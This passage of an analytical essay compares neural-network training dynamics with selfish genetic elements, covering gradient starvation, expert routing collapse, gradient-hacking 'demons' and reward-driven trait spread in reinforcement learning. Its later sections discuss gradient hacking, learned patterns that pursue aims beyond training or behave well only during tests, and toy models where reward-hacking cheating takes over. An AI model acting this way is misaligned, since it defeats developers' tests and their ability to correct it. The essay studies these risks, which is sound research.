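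These calculations assume very small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that large steps can undo the stronger pathway's lead. For two pathways of three weights each and a target of 1, the curvature of the loss is 3 when one pathway has all the strength and about 2.4 when they share it equally. Training is stable only up to a curvature of 2 divided by the step size, so a step size between about 0.67 and 0.84 rules out complete dominance but permits an equal split.

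In their simulations, one pathway first took the lead, as the small-step theory predicts. The weights then began to oscillate, which gradually shifted strength to the other pathway. A small nonlinear network did the same. Both arrangements fit the target perfectly, so the training loss was no higher when the first pathway dominated than after it declined.

### Gradient starvation

The part of a network that learns fastest is not always the most useful on new data. A network choosing between two answers usually learns by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability it gives to the right answer. If *z* is the network's score for that answer, the probability is *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), and the error signal from a training example is 1 − *p*.

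At first *z* is about 0, so the error signal is 0.5. Suppose an easily learned feature raises *z* to 5. The network then gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%, and the signal drops to 0.0067. Any other feature of the same example now receives a signal about 75 times weaker than at the start, however reliable that feature is.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It showed that a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of a feature present in only some of them. Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two overlapping features of unequal strength, in a simplified network whose output is a linear function of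 its weights.

The researchers tested the idea on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to decide whether each digit was below 5. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% in the test set.

After ordinary training, the network was right on 91.1% of the training images and 23.7% of the test images. The researchers then tried spectral decoupling, a penalty on large output scores. It keeps an easy feature from making the network very confident, which preserves some error signal for other features. With the penalty, accuracy was 70.0% on the training images and 68.4% on the test images. The network had still learned to use colour. On coloured images without digits, both versions were right only 9.4% of the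 time, but the version trained with the penalty relied more on shape when it was available.

The digit experiment probably overstates the role of starvation. Colour agreed with the training labels about 85% of the time and shape only 75%. Even a network that had learned both features perfectly would have done best in training by following colour whenever the two disagreed, so the misleading training data partly explain the poor test result.

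An experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, separates the two explanations better. With and without the penalty, the networks were right on 99.9% of the training images and about 93% of ordinary test images. On test images altered slightly in ways designed to cause mistakes, accuracy was 30.1% after ordinary training and 67.7% with the penalty. Ordinary training therefore made the network more fragile without improving its normal accuracy. The result fits gradient starvation, although the penalty could have helped in other ways too.

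Whether starvation harms a network can also depend on which examples are used to judge it. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. The penalty reduced average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%, but raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 40.4% to 83.2%. They also say starvation can be useful when new data resemble the training data, because it may stop the network from learning weak features that would only fit noise.

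### Early winners in later training

A feature that crowds out others early in training can also hurt performance when the task changes. Kleinman and colleagues trained deep linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers, first on one task and then on another. Features from the first task sometimes fit the new training data well enough to remove most of the error, but predicted the missing entries poorly. The effect was stronger in deeper networks.

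Similar competition occurs in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes competition between a circuit that memorises patterns from training and a more general one that infers the pattern from the current input. Near the boundary between the two outcomes, most training runs either developed the general circuit or switched to memorising, and few ended up in between. The paper attributes this to the general circuit forming so abruptly that it can remove the remaining error before the memorising circuit develops.

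The strategy a network learns first may not last. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a transformer on a task it could solve using either examples in its input or information stored in its weights. The ability to learn from the input appeared first, then gave way to a mixture of both strategies. The competing strategies shared some circuits, and this cooperation may be why the temporary one appeared at all. A model in which separate pathways only compete would leave out this cooperation.

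### When a few experts receive all the data

In the pathway models, one pathway can crowd out another only by removing error that the other could have reduced. Any remaining error keeps driving the growth of every pathway that could reduce it. This protection can fail in mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers consist of many smaller networks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router scores the experts, and the layer uses only the few with the highest scores.

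Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, notes that an expert the router doesn't select gets no gradient from that token. Even a large error by the network on that token doesn't train the unselected experts.

Suppose two experts, A and B, have initial errors of 0.50 and 0.51 on every token. Full training would reduce A's error to 0.20 and B's to 0.10. Because A starts slightly ahead, a router that always picks the currently better expert will always pick A. A improves, B never gets any data, and the network ends up with an error of 0.20 instead of 0.10, even though every step lowered the loss.

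Real routers are more complicated, but *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reports the same feedback. The router tended to settle on a few experts, which then trained faster, so it selected them even more. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) calls this routing collapse and says it leaves the remaining experts undertrained. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), uneven use of experts wastes parameters and lowers the model's performance.

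Routing collapse is the clearest case here of a part whose growth leaves the training loss higher than it would otherwise be. It only partly matches defection, because the favoured experts improve the network as they grow. The loss is higher because the network misses the improvement that the neglected experts would have made.

### How designers balance the load

The older remedy is to add a load-balancing loss to the main one. For *n* experts, a common version is

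λ × *n* × (sum of *f*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ over all experts),

where *f*ᵢ is the fraction of selections that go to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts, the part after λ is 1 if all are equally busy and 4 if one gets everything. Training lowers the router's probabilities for busy experts most strongly.

Like other auxiliary objectives, the penalty can worsen the main loss. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes choosing the penalty's strength as a trade-off between balance and performance. A strong penalty can send a token to an expert that handles it less well, just because that expert has been idle.

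The penalty also measures balance imperfectly. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that the penalty isn't at its lowest when routing is balanced. Suppose a router chooses the first of two experts for 75% of tokens, giving it a probability of 0.51 each time, and the second for the rest, giving it a probability of 1. The first expert's average probability is about 0.38 and the second's about 0.62. The part after λ is then 2 × (0.75 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.62), or about 0.88, which is lower than the value of 1 for an even split.

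A newer method avoids most of this conflict by adding an adjustable number, called a bias, to each expert's score before the router selects experts. After each batch, the training program slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.60 and an underloaded one scores 0.55 for a group of tokens, and each bias moves by 0.001 per batch. The gap shrinks by 0.002 per batch, so the second expert starts to receive those tokens after about 25 batches. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains that this redirects tokens without adding a competing term to the gradients. The biases can still affect the main loss indirectly by changing which expert processes and learns from each token.

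Recent models use different combinations of these methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses biases and a weak balancing loss that prevents extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text. In the first few layers, it instead uses hash routing, where a fixed formula assigns tokens to experts by token identity. Li reports that Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 2025 model with 128 experts per layer, uses 8 of them for each token and balances the load across a whole batch. Individual texts can then use the experts unevenly, which leaves room for the experts to specialise.

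Some designs also reduce the competition itself. DeepSeek's models have shared experts that process every token, so the other experts have less need to learn the same common knowledge. Qwen3 has no shared experts and relies on batch-wide balancing to let common abilities form among its ordinary experts.

### Does load balancing resemble policing?

Load balancing limits the growth of successful experts for the benefit of the whole network, as policing does in animal societies. But policing by honeybee workers and the suppression of meiotic drivers act against specific ways of gaining at others' expense, while a load-balancing rule depends only on how many tokens an expert receives. It therefore holds back an expert that receives many tokens because it works well, and does nothing about one that makes the output worse while receiving an average number.

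Load balancing is more like fair meiosis, which gives both alleles in a pair an equal share of the gametes. Load balancing gives each expert a similar share of the training data, however good the expert currently is. Hash routing is the closest parallel, because an expert can't change its share by improving faster than the others.

In organisms, however, equal shares tie an allele's success to that of its carriers, whereas in a mixture-of-experts model they ensure that every expert receives enough data to improve. Gradient descent on the main loss then makes the experts useful.

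Designers also balance experts for speed, which is unrelated to cheating. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and an overloaded processor delays the rest. Li warns that an even load is good for speed but doesn't show that the experts have learned usefully different things. When a busy expert is a problem for the hardware but not for learning, engineers can move it to another processor or run copies of it on several, which evens out the work without changing which expert handles each token.

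## Can a pattern in the weights slow training and so persist?

When one pathway crowds out another, or a router sends all the data to a few experts, the winners grow because they reduce the network's loss. In *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth conjectured that a pattern could also win by obstructing the search for a lower loss.

Wentworth pictures training as a ball rolling down a hilly surface whose height is the loss. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it and some random noise, so a small bump can hide a steep drop. Where two bumps push the ball in different directions, it ends up next to the one that pushes harder. On some surfaces, a bump that steers the ball once tends to keep steering it. The ball should then spend more and more of its path beside bumps that control it strongly and keep it away from other bumps. Eventually it rolls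 along a narrow, winding channel with high walls and almost no slope. Wentworth calls the patterns behind such channels "demons" and takes no position on whether they would be intelligent.

One of his examples is genes that bias their own transmission. Another is the origin of metabolism. Chemical systems tend towards states of lower free energy, but barriers slow them down, and some early chemicals happened to raise or lower these barriers in ways that produced more of the same chemicals. His third example is a company whose managers choose actions that look good over actions that make money, and then change how the company evaluates them, which widens the gap between looking good and making money.

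The feedback in these examples comes from genes and chemicals copying themselves. A bump in a loss surface makes no copies, so a demon in a neural network would need another source of feedback. Wentworth thought demons would require a rich search space with some structure, but he left open which properties matter and whether anyone could quantify them. In the comments on his post, he added that a surface of pure noise, where nearby points are nearly unrelated, would probably not produce demons.

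### Hills that strengthen themselves

In February 2020, a writer using the name DaemonicSigil built a small model called Tessellating Hills to see whether a demon could form under gradient descent. Training minimises

loss = −*x*₀ + ε × (*x*₁*h*₁ + *x*₂*h*₂ + … + *x*₁₆*h*₁₆).

The 17 coordinates, *x*₀ to *x*₁₆, represent weights. Each *h* is a fixed landscape of hills and valleys, made from five random waves, that repeats every 2π along every coordinate. In the sum, each landscape's height is proportional to its own coordinate times ε, which is 0.0025. All the coordinates start at zero, so the surface begins as a smooth ramp on which the loss falls as *x*₀ rises.

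Each step moved the coordinates a fixed distance of 0.2 downhill and added random noise of about the same size. For the first 2,500 of the 5,000 steps, *x*₀ rose steadily while the others wandered. Then a combination of landscapes began to strengthen itself rapidly, and some of the other coordinates rose or fell sharply. These changes slowed after about step 3,500, and from about step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley.

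A version with a single wave shows where the feedback comes from. Let the loss be

−*x* + ε*y* × sin(*x* − *y*).

As *x* increases, the weights cross a series of diagonal ridges of height ε*y*. On the way up a ridge, the slope also pushes *y* up, and on the way down it pushes *y* back. The climb takes longer than the descent because the ridge opposes the ramp, so *y* gains a little with each crossing. While the ridges are low, *y* grows at an average rate of about (ε*y*)², so doubling *y* makes it grow about four times as fast.

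As a result, *y* grows slowly for a long time and then suddenly takes off. With ε at 0.0025 and ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.2, *y* takes about 9,800 steps to go from 40 to 80, about 4,600 to go from 80 to 160, and about 700 more to reach 200. The weights then can't get over the next ridge. They slide along the trough between two ridges, so *x* rises at half its former rate while *y* keeps growing and deepens the trough. The full model takes off sooner because it has more waves and steeper ones. Some of these waves also cross the troughs, so a trough can end in a pit where progress stops.

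If *y* is negative, the same drift moves it back towards zero and flattens the ridges. A landscape therefore grows only if it happens to push its coordinate in the direction that strengthens the landscape. DaemonicSigil regarded this as selection, since the landscape with the strongest such push should outcompete the others.

### Trapping or selection?

One commenter pointed out that the formula guarantees this feedback, because it multiplies each landscape by a coordinate that the landscape can push. In a real network, moving the weights in some direction might strengthen whatever pushed them there, but only by chance. DaemonicSigil agreed that the model was contrived and said it didn't show how common demons are.

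Another commenter suspected that the fixed step length made training seem to stall when the weights were only bouncing from side to side. If the slope is 1 along *x*₀ and 5 in some other direction, a step of length 0.2 moves *x*₀ by only about 0.04, whereas ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 would move it by 0.2. Replies noted that the graphs showed no regular oscillation, and that the landscapes also vary along *x*₀ and so can directly block progress in that direction.

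In the single-wave version, *x* slows down under ordinary gradient descent too, which supports the replies. But fixed steps may help keep the weights in the valley afterwards. Ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 is unstable where the curvature is above 10, so it could jump out of a valley that had become too sharp. A step of fixed length does not grow as the sides get steeper.

A more serious objection came from a commenter who reproduced the stall with just one extra coordinate and a larger ε of 0.10. That setup has only one landscape, so competition between landscapes can't explain the stall. DaemonicSigil tried other random settings, found some that didn't stall, and took this as a sign that selection still mattered. The commenter replied that in one of these cases the ridges lay exactly across the path of *x*₀, which should be very rare in many dimensions. Even in that case,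 progress slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps. Perhaps the weights simply get caught on the first slanting ridge they meet.

This simpler explanation is enough for the one-coordinate version. With 16 landscapes, some competition is plausible. A landscape with a head start grows disproportionately fast, as the stronger of two deep pathways does, and because the step length is fixed, movement along one coordinate leaves less for the others. But showing selection would take many runs to test whether landscapes that steer more strongly win more often than expected from their position along the path. The published discussion does not include this comparison.

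We also don't know what happens in larger spaces, where a search has more ways around an obstacle. Ulisse Mini ran the model with 1,000 extra coordinates for 10,000 steps. The search seemed to be heading for a minimum, but Mini wasn't sure whether the settings needed to change at that scale. They probably did, because a step of 0.2 can then pass over a hill. A typical wave repeats about every 1.1 units in its steepest direction in the original model, but about every 0.14 units with 1,000 extra coordinates and the same recipe.

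In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a critique of a prominent AI pessimist, Quintin Pope (2023) reads Mini's run as weak evidence that more dimensions make demons less likely. Even that is a lot to conclude from a run whose steps may have been longer than the hills in its loss landscape. Pope has better support for calling the original scenario extremely unnatural and for saying that nobody had clearly shown gradient descent producing demons under realistic conditions.

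No one appears to have since tested this directly in a real neural network. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), like the discussion at EleutherAI, reports no success in building a subnetwork that steers its own training.

### Patterns that last without making copies

Researchers have found patterns that persist in real networks, but for reasons that involve no competition. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, studied loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time learns a new task less well than a fresh network would. They describe two kinds of trap. A frozen neuron's output no longer responds to small changes in its input, so the slopes for its incoming weights are zero. Cloned neurons always produce the same output and receive the same error signal, so training can't make them differ.

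The clones that Chen and colleagues studied had identical weights, but Joudaki and colleagues found that clones can have different individual weights. Suppose two cloned neurons feed into two others. One receiver weights them 0.7 and 0.3, and the other weights them 0.3 and 0.7. Both receivers get the same total input, so they are clones too. All four weights then have the same slope, so each update changes them equally and preserves the arrangement.

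To test this, the researchers trained a network, widened it so that the new neurons duplicated old ones, and continued training. In a simple fully connected network, the duplicates stayed together under both stochastic gradient descent and Adam. But a single step with added noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them, and dropout also worked. In vision transformers, which process images, a small disturbance also moved the network out of the duplicated state, but not far from it.

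Exact clones are therefore fragile, but neurons that are only similar can be hard to separate. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with two ReLU neurons. The first task drives both neurons to respond to nearly the same direction in the input, and the second rewards them for pointing in opposite directions. If the angle between them is δ, only a fraction δ/π of inputs switch on one neuron but not the other. Only these inputs push the neurons apart. On every other input, the two receive the same kind of update, and weight decay, a standard rule that steadily shrinks all the weights, brings them closer together.

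In one simulation, the researchers trained the network on the first task for 400,000 steps of size 0.001, with 16 inputs per batch. The angle shrinks by a factor of about *e*²⁰ in that time, or roughly 500 million. Gradient descent on the average loss would still separate the neurons after about 34,000 more steps, because it includes the rare inputs in exact proportion. Stochastic gradient descent has to draw one of them by chance. The expected number it will draw before the neurons separate is about

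*b*δ/(πλη),

where *b* is the batch size, λ the rate of weight decay (here 0.05) and η the step size. If the neurons start about one radian apart, this comes to about 0.0002, however long training continues within the enormous period that the theory covers. In all four runs shown, the network drew no such input and its loss stayed near 0.6. The best loss it could reach was about 0.19.

This comes closer than Tessellating Hills to a natural example of a pattern that slows training and so persists. It even has some feedback, because the longer the neurons go without an informative input, the closer together they move and the rarer those inputs become. But the proof covers only two neurons and about 1% of random starting points, and with a short enough first task the neurons do separate. The pair also doesn't beat any other pattern; it persists because the second task can't remove what the first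 put in place.

Moving the nearly identical neurons apart would lower the average loss, so they aren't at a local minimum, where no small change would help. They stay together because almost no batch contains evidence for separating them. Elmore's idea of a circuit that lasts only because training fails to rewrite it describes the same kind of persistence. The neurons aren't a demon in Wentworth's sense, which would also require competition between patterns that push the search in different directions, with the more effective ones winning repeatedly.

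An example from the discussion of his post shows how easily a feedback loop can be mistaken for selection. EURISKO, an early AI program, searched for useful rules of thumb, and one of its rules added its own name as the creator of other useful rules. The commenter who raised the example first called it a demon, but later doubted this because nothing seemed likely to displace the rule. A search that gets stuck in the first sufficiently deep local optimum hasn't compared it with any others.

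### Can persistence build an adaptation?

Even if some patterns in the weights outlast others, patterns may not get better at lasting over time. Biologists face the same question with systems that don't reproduce as wholes, such as ecosystems and the chemical mixtures from which life arose. In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) examine the idea that arrangements which last longer become more common without any copying. They accept it as a useful description of such systems, but argue that differences in persistence can't produce cumulative change unless something keeps supplying new variation.

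Suppose a box holds 1,000 patterns, some sturdier than others. As the fragile ones disappear, the average sturdiness rises, but it can never exceed that of the sturdiest original pattern. Copying with small errors removes this limit, because each survivor becomes the starting point for new variants. Without copying, new variants must come from elsewhere, such as parts of broken patterns combining in new ways.

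For Thomas and colleagues, selection also requires several arrangements that exist side by side, so successive states of a single system don't count. By that criterion, the history of one network's weights is not a case of selection. The many patterns inside the network might undergo selection if training kept generating new ones and the longer-lasting ones came to predominate. Thomas and colleagues cite a chemical experiment in which some molecular patterns persisted in a single mixture through repeated wetting and drying, but they treat this as something that can happen before selection among many systems becomes possible.

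Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that a single system can undergo cumulative selection without anything reproducing, if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and variation is slow enough that it doesn't destroy gains faster than they accumulate. His model is a single combination lock, never copied, on which correct letters stay in place while the wrong ones keep spinning. Suppose it has ten wheels, each with a 1% chance per turn of landing on the right letter. Getting all ten right at once would take 10²⁰ turns on average. If each correct letter stays, it takes about 990 turns, even when the wheels have to be solved in a fixed order.

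Arthur counts neural-network training as an example. A state lasts longer when the updates to the weights are small. This usually favors good states, because slopes are usually steep when the loss is far from its minimum and shallow near it. But updates can also be small in bad states, as with Zhao's nearly identical neurons, which training barely pushes apart even though their loss is three times the best possible value. So Arthur's argument is compatible with harmful patterns that persist.

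Such patterns wouldn't necessarily become more elaborate. The lock works because each correct letter stays in place while the others go on changing. A harmful pattern would likewise have to keep some parts fixed while others varied, and each improvement would have to make the whole pattern last longer. A frozen neuron's incoming weights don't vary at all. The nearly identical neurons do become harder to separate, but only because they move steadily closer together, which adds no new parts. Most of an ordinary update also follows the slope of the loss rather than varying at random, so it tends to remove harmful variations wherever training can detect them.

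Arthur and Thomas and colleagues therefore disagree about whether selection needs a population, but on both accounts lasting improvement depends on a continuing supply of variation. A demon would also be more vulnerable than a selfish gene, because if it existed only once, in one network, a single update could destroy it and any improvements it had accumulated. A transposon with a dozen copies survives the loss of one, and the *t* haplotype survives the death of any single mouse.

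## Does reinforcement learning select among traits inside a model?

Reinforcement learning acts on a single network's outputs much as selection acts on a population. In this training, now a standard late stage for language models, the model writes several answers to the same question. A grader, often an automatic check of the final answer, gives each one a score called the reward. The training program then adjusts the weights to make answers with above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely. Habits that happen to be common in the higher-scoring answers can also spread, even if the grader doesn't check for them.

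### How quickly does a rewarded behaviour spread?

Suppose a model responds to a question with behaviour A with probability *p* and otherwise with behaviour B, and A earns *D* more reward on average. Raising *p* slightly then raises the average reward by *D* times as much. Training doesn't set *p* directly, however. It moves the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and a small change in the log-odds changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. Following the slope of the average reward therefore changes the log-odds at each step by

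step size × *p*(1 − *p*)*D*.

When the advantage *D* is 0.5, *p*(1 − *p*)*D* is 0.0098 for a behaviour with *p* = 0.02 and 0.125 for one with *p* = 0.5. The log-odds of the more common behaviour therefore move about 13 times as fast, because the model can earn reward for a behaviour only by producing it.

Population biologists describe competing types with the replicator equation, in which each type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. With two types, the log-odds change at a constant rate *D*, no matter how rare one type is. With a step size of 0.1 and *D* at 0.5, a behaviour rises from 2% to 50% in about 80 steps under the replicator equation and about 1,100 under the basic rule. Starting from 0.2%, reaching 50% takes about 120 and 10,000 steps, respectively.

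The two agree if training uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's behaviour rather than how far it moves the weights. In this example, that means dividing by *p*(1 − *p*), which leaves *D*. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) credit the link between replicator dynamics and the natural gradient to a 2022 paper by Raab, de Alfaro and Liu. In a large network the match is approximate, because the same weights affect many behaviours.

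A common method called GRPO falls in between. It compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question and divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. If A always earns 1 and B always earns 0, that spread is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so in large groups a behaviour at 50% moves about 3.6 times as fast as one at 2%, instead of 13 times. Groups are often small, however. In a group of eight answers, a behaviour with a probability of 2% is absent 85% of the time, and the group then provides no information about it.

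Large training runs partly make up for a behaviour's rarity by generating more outputs. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning in which a model with 501 billion weights generated over 100 million outputs. A behaviour that appears once in a million outputs would turn up about 100 times in such a run.

Many of the behaviours that spread during reinforcement learning are already present when it begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that this training can teach a model which of the strategies learned from its original training data to use for different problems. Choosing the right strategy sometimes contributed more to the gains than getting better at one. Natural selection can likewise act quickly when a population already contains useful variants.

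### Why head starts matter

Two types with equal fitness keep the same ratio under the replicator equation, but under the basic rule of reinforcement learning the ratio shifts toward the more common one. The research group Geodesic showed this in a toy model where each action has its own adjustable score. Training changes that score by the action's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average.

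Suppose two actions each earn a reward of 1, a third earns nothing, and their probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The average reward is 0.3, so both rewarded actions have an advantage of 0.7. The first action's score rises by 0.14 times the step size, while the second's rises by only 0.07 times the step size. The ratio of the first action's probability to the second's therefore grows as long as the third action still has some probability, much as the stronger of two deep pathways extends its lead.

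Chance can give one trait a head start. When Geodesic simulated training with small batches and two equally good actions that began equally common, either action could come to dominate, depending on which the model happened to sample early. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation. Similarly, in a small population of organisms, chance can make one of two equally fit alleles replace the other.

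A common behaviour's head start can also delay a rarer one that earns more. In a second version of the model, honest work earns 0.8 on average because it doesn't solve every task, while cheating always earns 1. Suppose 80% of attempts earn nothing, 18% are honest and 2% cheat. The score for honest work then rises almost seven times as fast as the score for cheating. Once honest work makes up 97% of attempts and cheating 3%, only cheating earns more than the average. Its score rises very slowly at first, but with enough training it takes over, so a low starting probability only delays cheating in this model.

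If the reward doesn't distinguish two behaviours, nothing later corrects the head start. In the third version of Geodesic's toy model, two internal patterns complete the training task equally well, but one of them usually fails in new situations. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two had identical success rates throughout training but performed very differently in new situations. Geodesic cites a 2026 experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues that produced similar results in language models deliberately prepared with a mixture of patterns. Geodesic offers the toy models as illustrations, and they don't show how often such mixtures arise naturally.

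The reward may also not depend on how a model words its reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before answering, and some drift into strange or apparently meaningless language. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that training with automatically checked rewards puts no limit on this drift, whereas training on example answers does. In experiments, the drift appeared on new kinds of reasoning task that required behaviour the original model could not already produce. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. The drift is therefore not always like a mutation with no effect, because ruling out strange language can rule out some of the best-scoring answers.

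### Patterns that gain influence through behaviour

The grader scores only the output, but training changes the weights that produced it. In December 2025, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offered a way to reason from outputs to weights. It describes a model's decisions as resulting from many "cognitive patterns", computations that make certain actions more likely in certain contexts. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions would change without it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever contributed to well-rewarded actions, so a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

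Many patterns could do well under this rule. One might favour whatever actions seem likely to earn reward. Another might serve some long-term aim and produce well-rewarded behaviour because that keeps it influential after training. A third might be a patchwork of narrow habits, each suited to one kind of task. All three could produce the same behaviour during training. Which ones appear also depends on what the original model was like, and on whether training favours patterns that are simple or quick to compute. Many models probably finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

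If the reward is flawed, the motivation the designers wanted doesn't get the highest reward, because a model that always follows instructions scores lower than one that breaks them whenever doing so scores better. Training could still produce the intended motivation, since it rarely continues until behaviour is optimal. Developers also test models and change the training when they dislike the results, which adds a second round of selection. This can remove patterns that lead to open cheating, but it can also favour patterns that lead to good behaviour only during tests.

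The second possibility, a pattern whose aim lies beyond training, has a parallel in cancer. Selection during training can't act on harm that appears only afterwards, just as natural selection barely acts on tumours that appear late in an animal's life. The parallel is limited because a cancer cell harms the body as it multiplies, whereas such a pattern would help the model earn reward while the pattern gained influence.

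The post's author has since stressed that the selection model leaves out several things. Most importantly, a capable model might change its motivations by reflecting on them, which could matter more than anything the selection model includes. Motivations might also spread between copies of a model through shared memory or messages, as ideas spread between people. The original post already warned that early updates may steer later ones so strongly that a simple account of what earns reward would predict little. For example, an early penalty for one form of cheating could keep the model from ever discovering a subtler form that works.

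### Traits that ride along with reward

Soubki and colleagues studied traits that spread without being what the grader rewards, which they call hitchhikers. They treat every possible output as a member of a population. Training multiplies the probability of each output by a weight ω, the new probability divided by the old. If *s* measures how strongly an output shows some trait, the change in the trait's average level is

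Cov(ω, *s*) + E(ω × Δ*s*),

which is the Price equation in another setting. The first term is positive when training favours outputs with more of the trait. The second covers changes in the score of the same output. It is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, since a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and summaries appear in 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If one round of training raises the share of correct answers to 60%, ω is 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. The share of answers with summaries rises from 50% to 52%, although the grader ignores summaries. If training continued to treat all correct answers alike, that share would level off at 60% once every answer was correct.

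The first test used a table of 512 questions with 16 possible answers each. A hidden quality determined the chance of a reward, and the trait was correlated with that quality by design but had no effect on reward. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. The Price equation reproduced the trait's path almost perfectly, as expected, because it is an accounting identity and every probability was known. In real language models, the equation has to rely on samples, so it is more informative to test whether those estimates are good enough to use.

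In one such test, they trained a language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a user's suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on correctness. After training, they changed one wrong suggestion to another and measured how often the model's answer followed. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong one. When they were less accurate, or absent, changing the suggestion had almost no effect. The estimates from the Price equation were within 0.033 of the measured changes, on a scale where 1 means always following the suggestion.

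This is a good test of the accounting, but it is doubtful that it shows hitchhiking. A model that is bad at arithmetic earns more reward by copying a suggestion that is right half the time than by guessing among four options. Copying therefore causes the reward, whereas a hitchhiking trait only accompanies something else that does. This makes copying more like the colour shortcut in the digit experiment. Copying can also leave the model worse off than it might have been, since a model that always copies gets only half the answers right.

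Another experiment tracked activity inside a model with two billion weights as it trained on school-level word problems. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. From 32,768 features, they chose five whose activity was positively correlated with reward, five with a negative correlation and five with almost none. Over 20 training steps, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the third stayed near its starting level. Most of the change happened by the fifth step, although the model kept improving at the problems after that. Predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

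To keep the second term of the equation at zero, Soubki and colleagues froze the layer they measured and every layer before it. A feature could therefore become more active only if the model wrote different text. The result shows selection among outputs, but not whether the same approach works when training also changes how the model represents a feature. They also say that the equation accounts for changes between saved versions of a model but can't yet predict them.

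### Is a hitchhiking trait like a linked gene?

A gene close to the *t* haplotype's driving genes reaches most of a carrier male's pups even if it contributes nothing to the drive. Reinforcement learning can similarly strengthen a trait that didn't help produce a correct answer, because the reward applies to the whole output. The training program doesn't identify which sentence made the answer correct, so it makes the rest of the answer more likely too.

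Linked genes stay together because they are neighbours on a chromosome, and recombination eventually separates them. A model, by contrast, produces each new output from its weights, so a trait stays associated with good answers only if whatever leads the model to good answers also tends to produce the trait. This is closer to pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several features. Soubki and colleagues mention the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev began breeding for tameness in 1959, which within a few generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Pleiotropy is one possible explanation, in which case recombination couldn't separate the features.

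A hitchhiking trait can spread even if it reduces the reward of every output that contains it. Suppose half of a model's answers use a careful method that receives a reward of 0.9, and half use a careless one that receives 0.4. A verbal habit lowers the reward of any answer by 0.05, but it appears in 80% of careful answers and only 20% of careless ones. Answers with the habit then average 0.75, and answers without it average 0.50. The habit becomes more common because it occurs mostly in answers that use the better method.

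The habit could even become more common among the careful answers. Under Geodesic's rule, careful answers with the habit have an advantage of 0.225 and a probability of 0.4, so their score rises by 0.09 times the step size. Careful answers without it have a larger advantage, 0.275, but a probability of only 0.1, so their score rises by about 0.03 times the step size. Once careless answers have disappeared, the habit is only a disadvantage and slowly declines. If it has reached 98% by then, *p*(1 − *p*)*D* is about 0.001, compared with 0.06 when it began to spread, so training could easily stop before the habit disappears.

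Reinforcement learning raises the average reward throughout training if the steps are small and the samples representative. A meiotic driver can lower a population's average fitness as it spreads, because its gain inside each carrier can outweigh the carriers' losses. That gain is the second term of the Price equation for groups. A model's habit gains only through the first term, because outputs that contain it tend to earn more reward, and it has no mechanism for becoming more likely in outputs that earn less.

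Reinforcement learning involves real selection, but it selects among behaviours according to the reward for the whole output. A trait that lowers reward can persist because it accompanies a useful one, as a harmful mutation can spread with a beneficial gene on the same chromosome. To defect as a selfish genetic element does, the trait would need a way to spread that didn't depend on reward. A flaw in the grader wouldn't provide one, since cheating that fools the grader raises the reward, though it harms the designers' aims.

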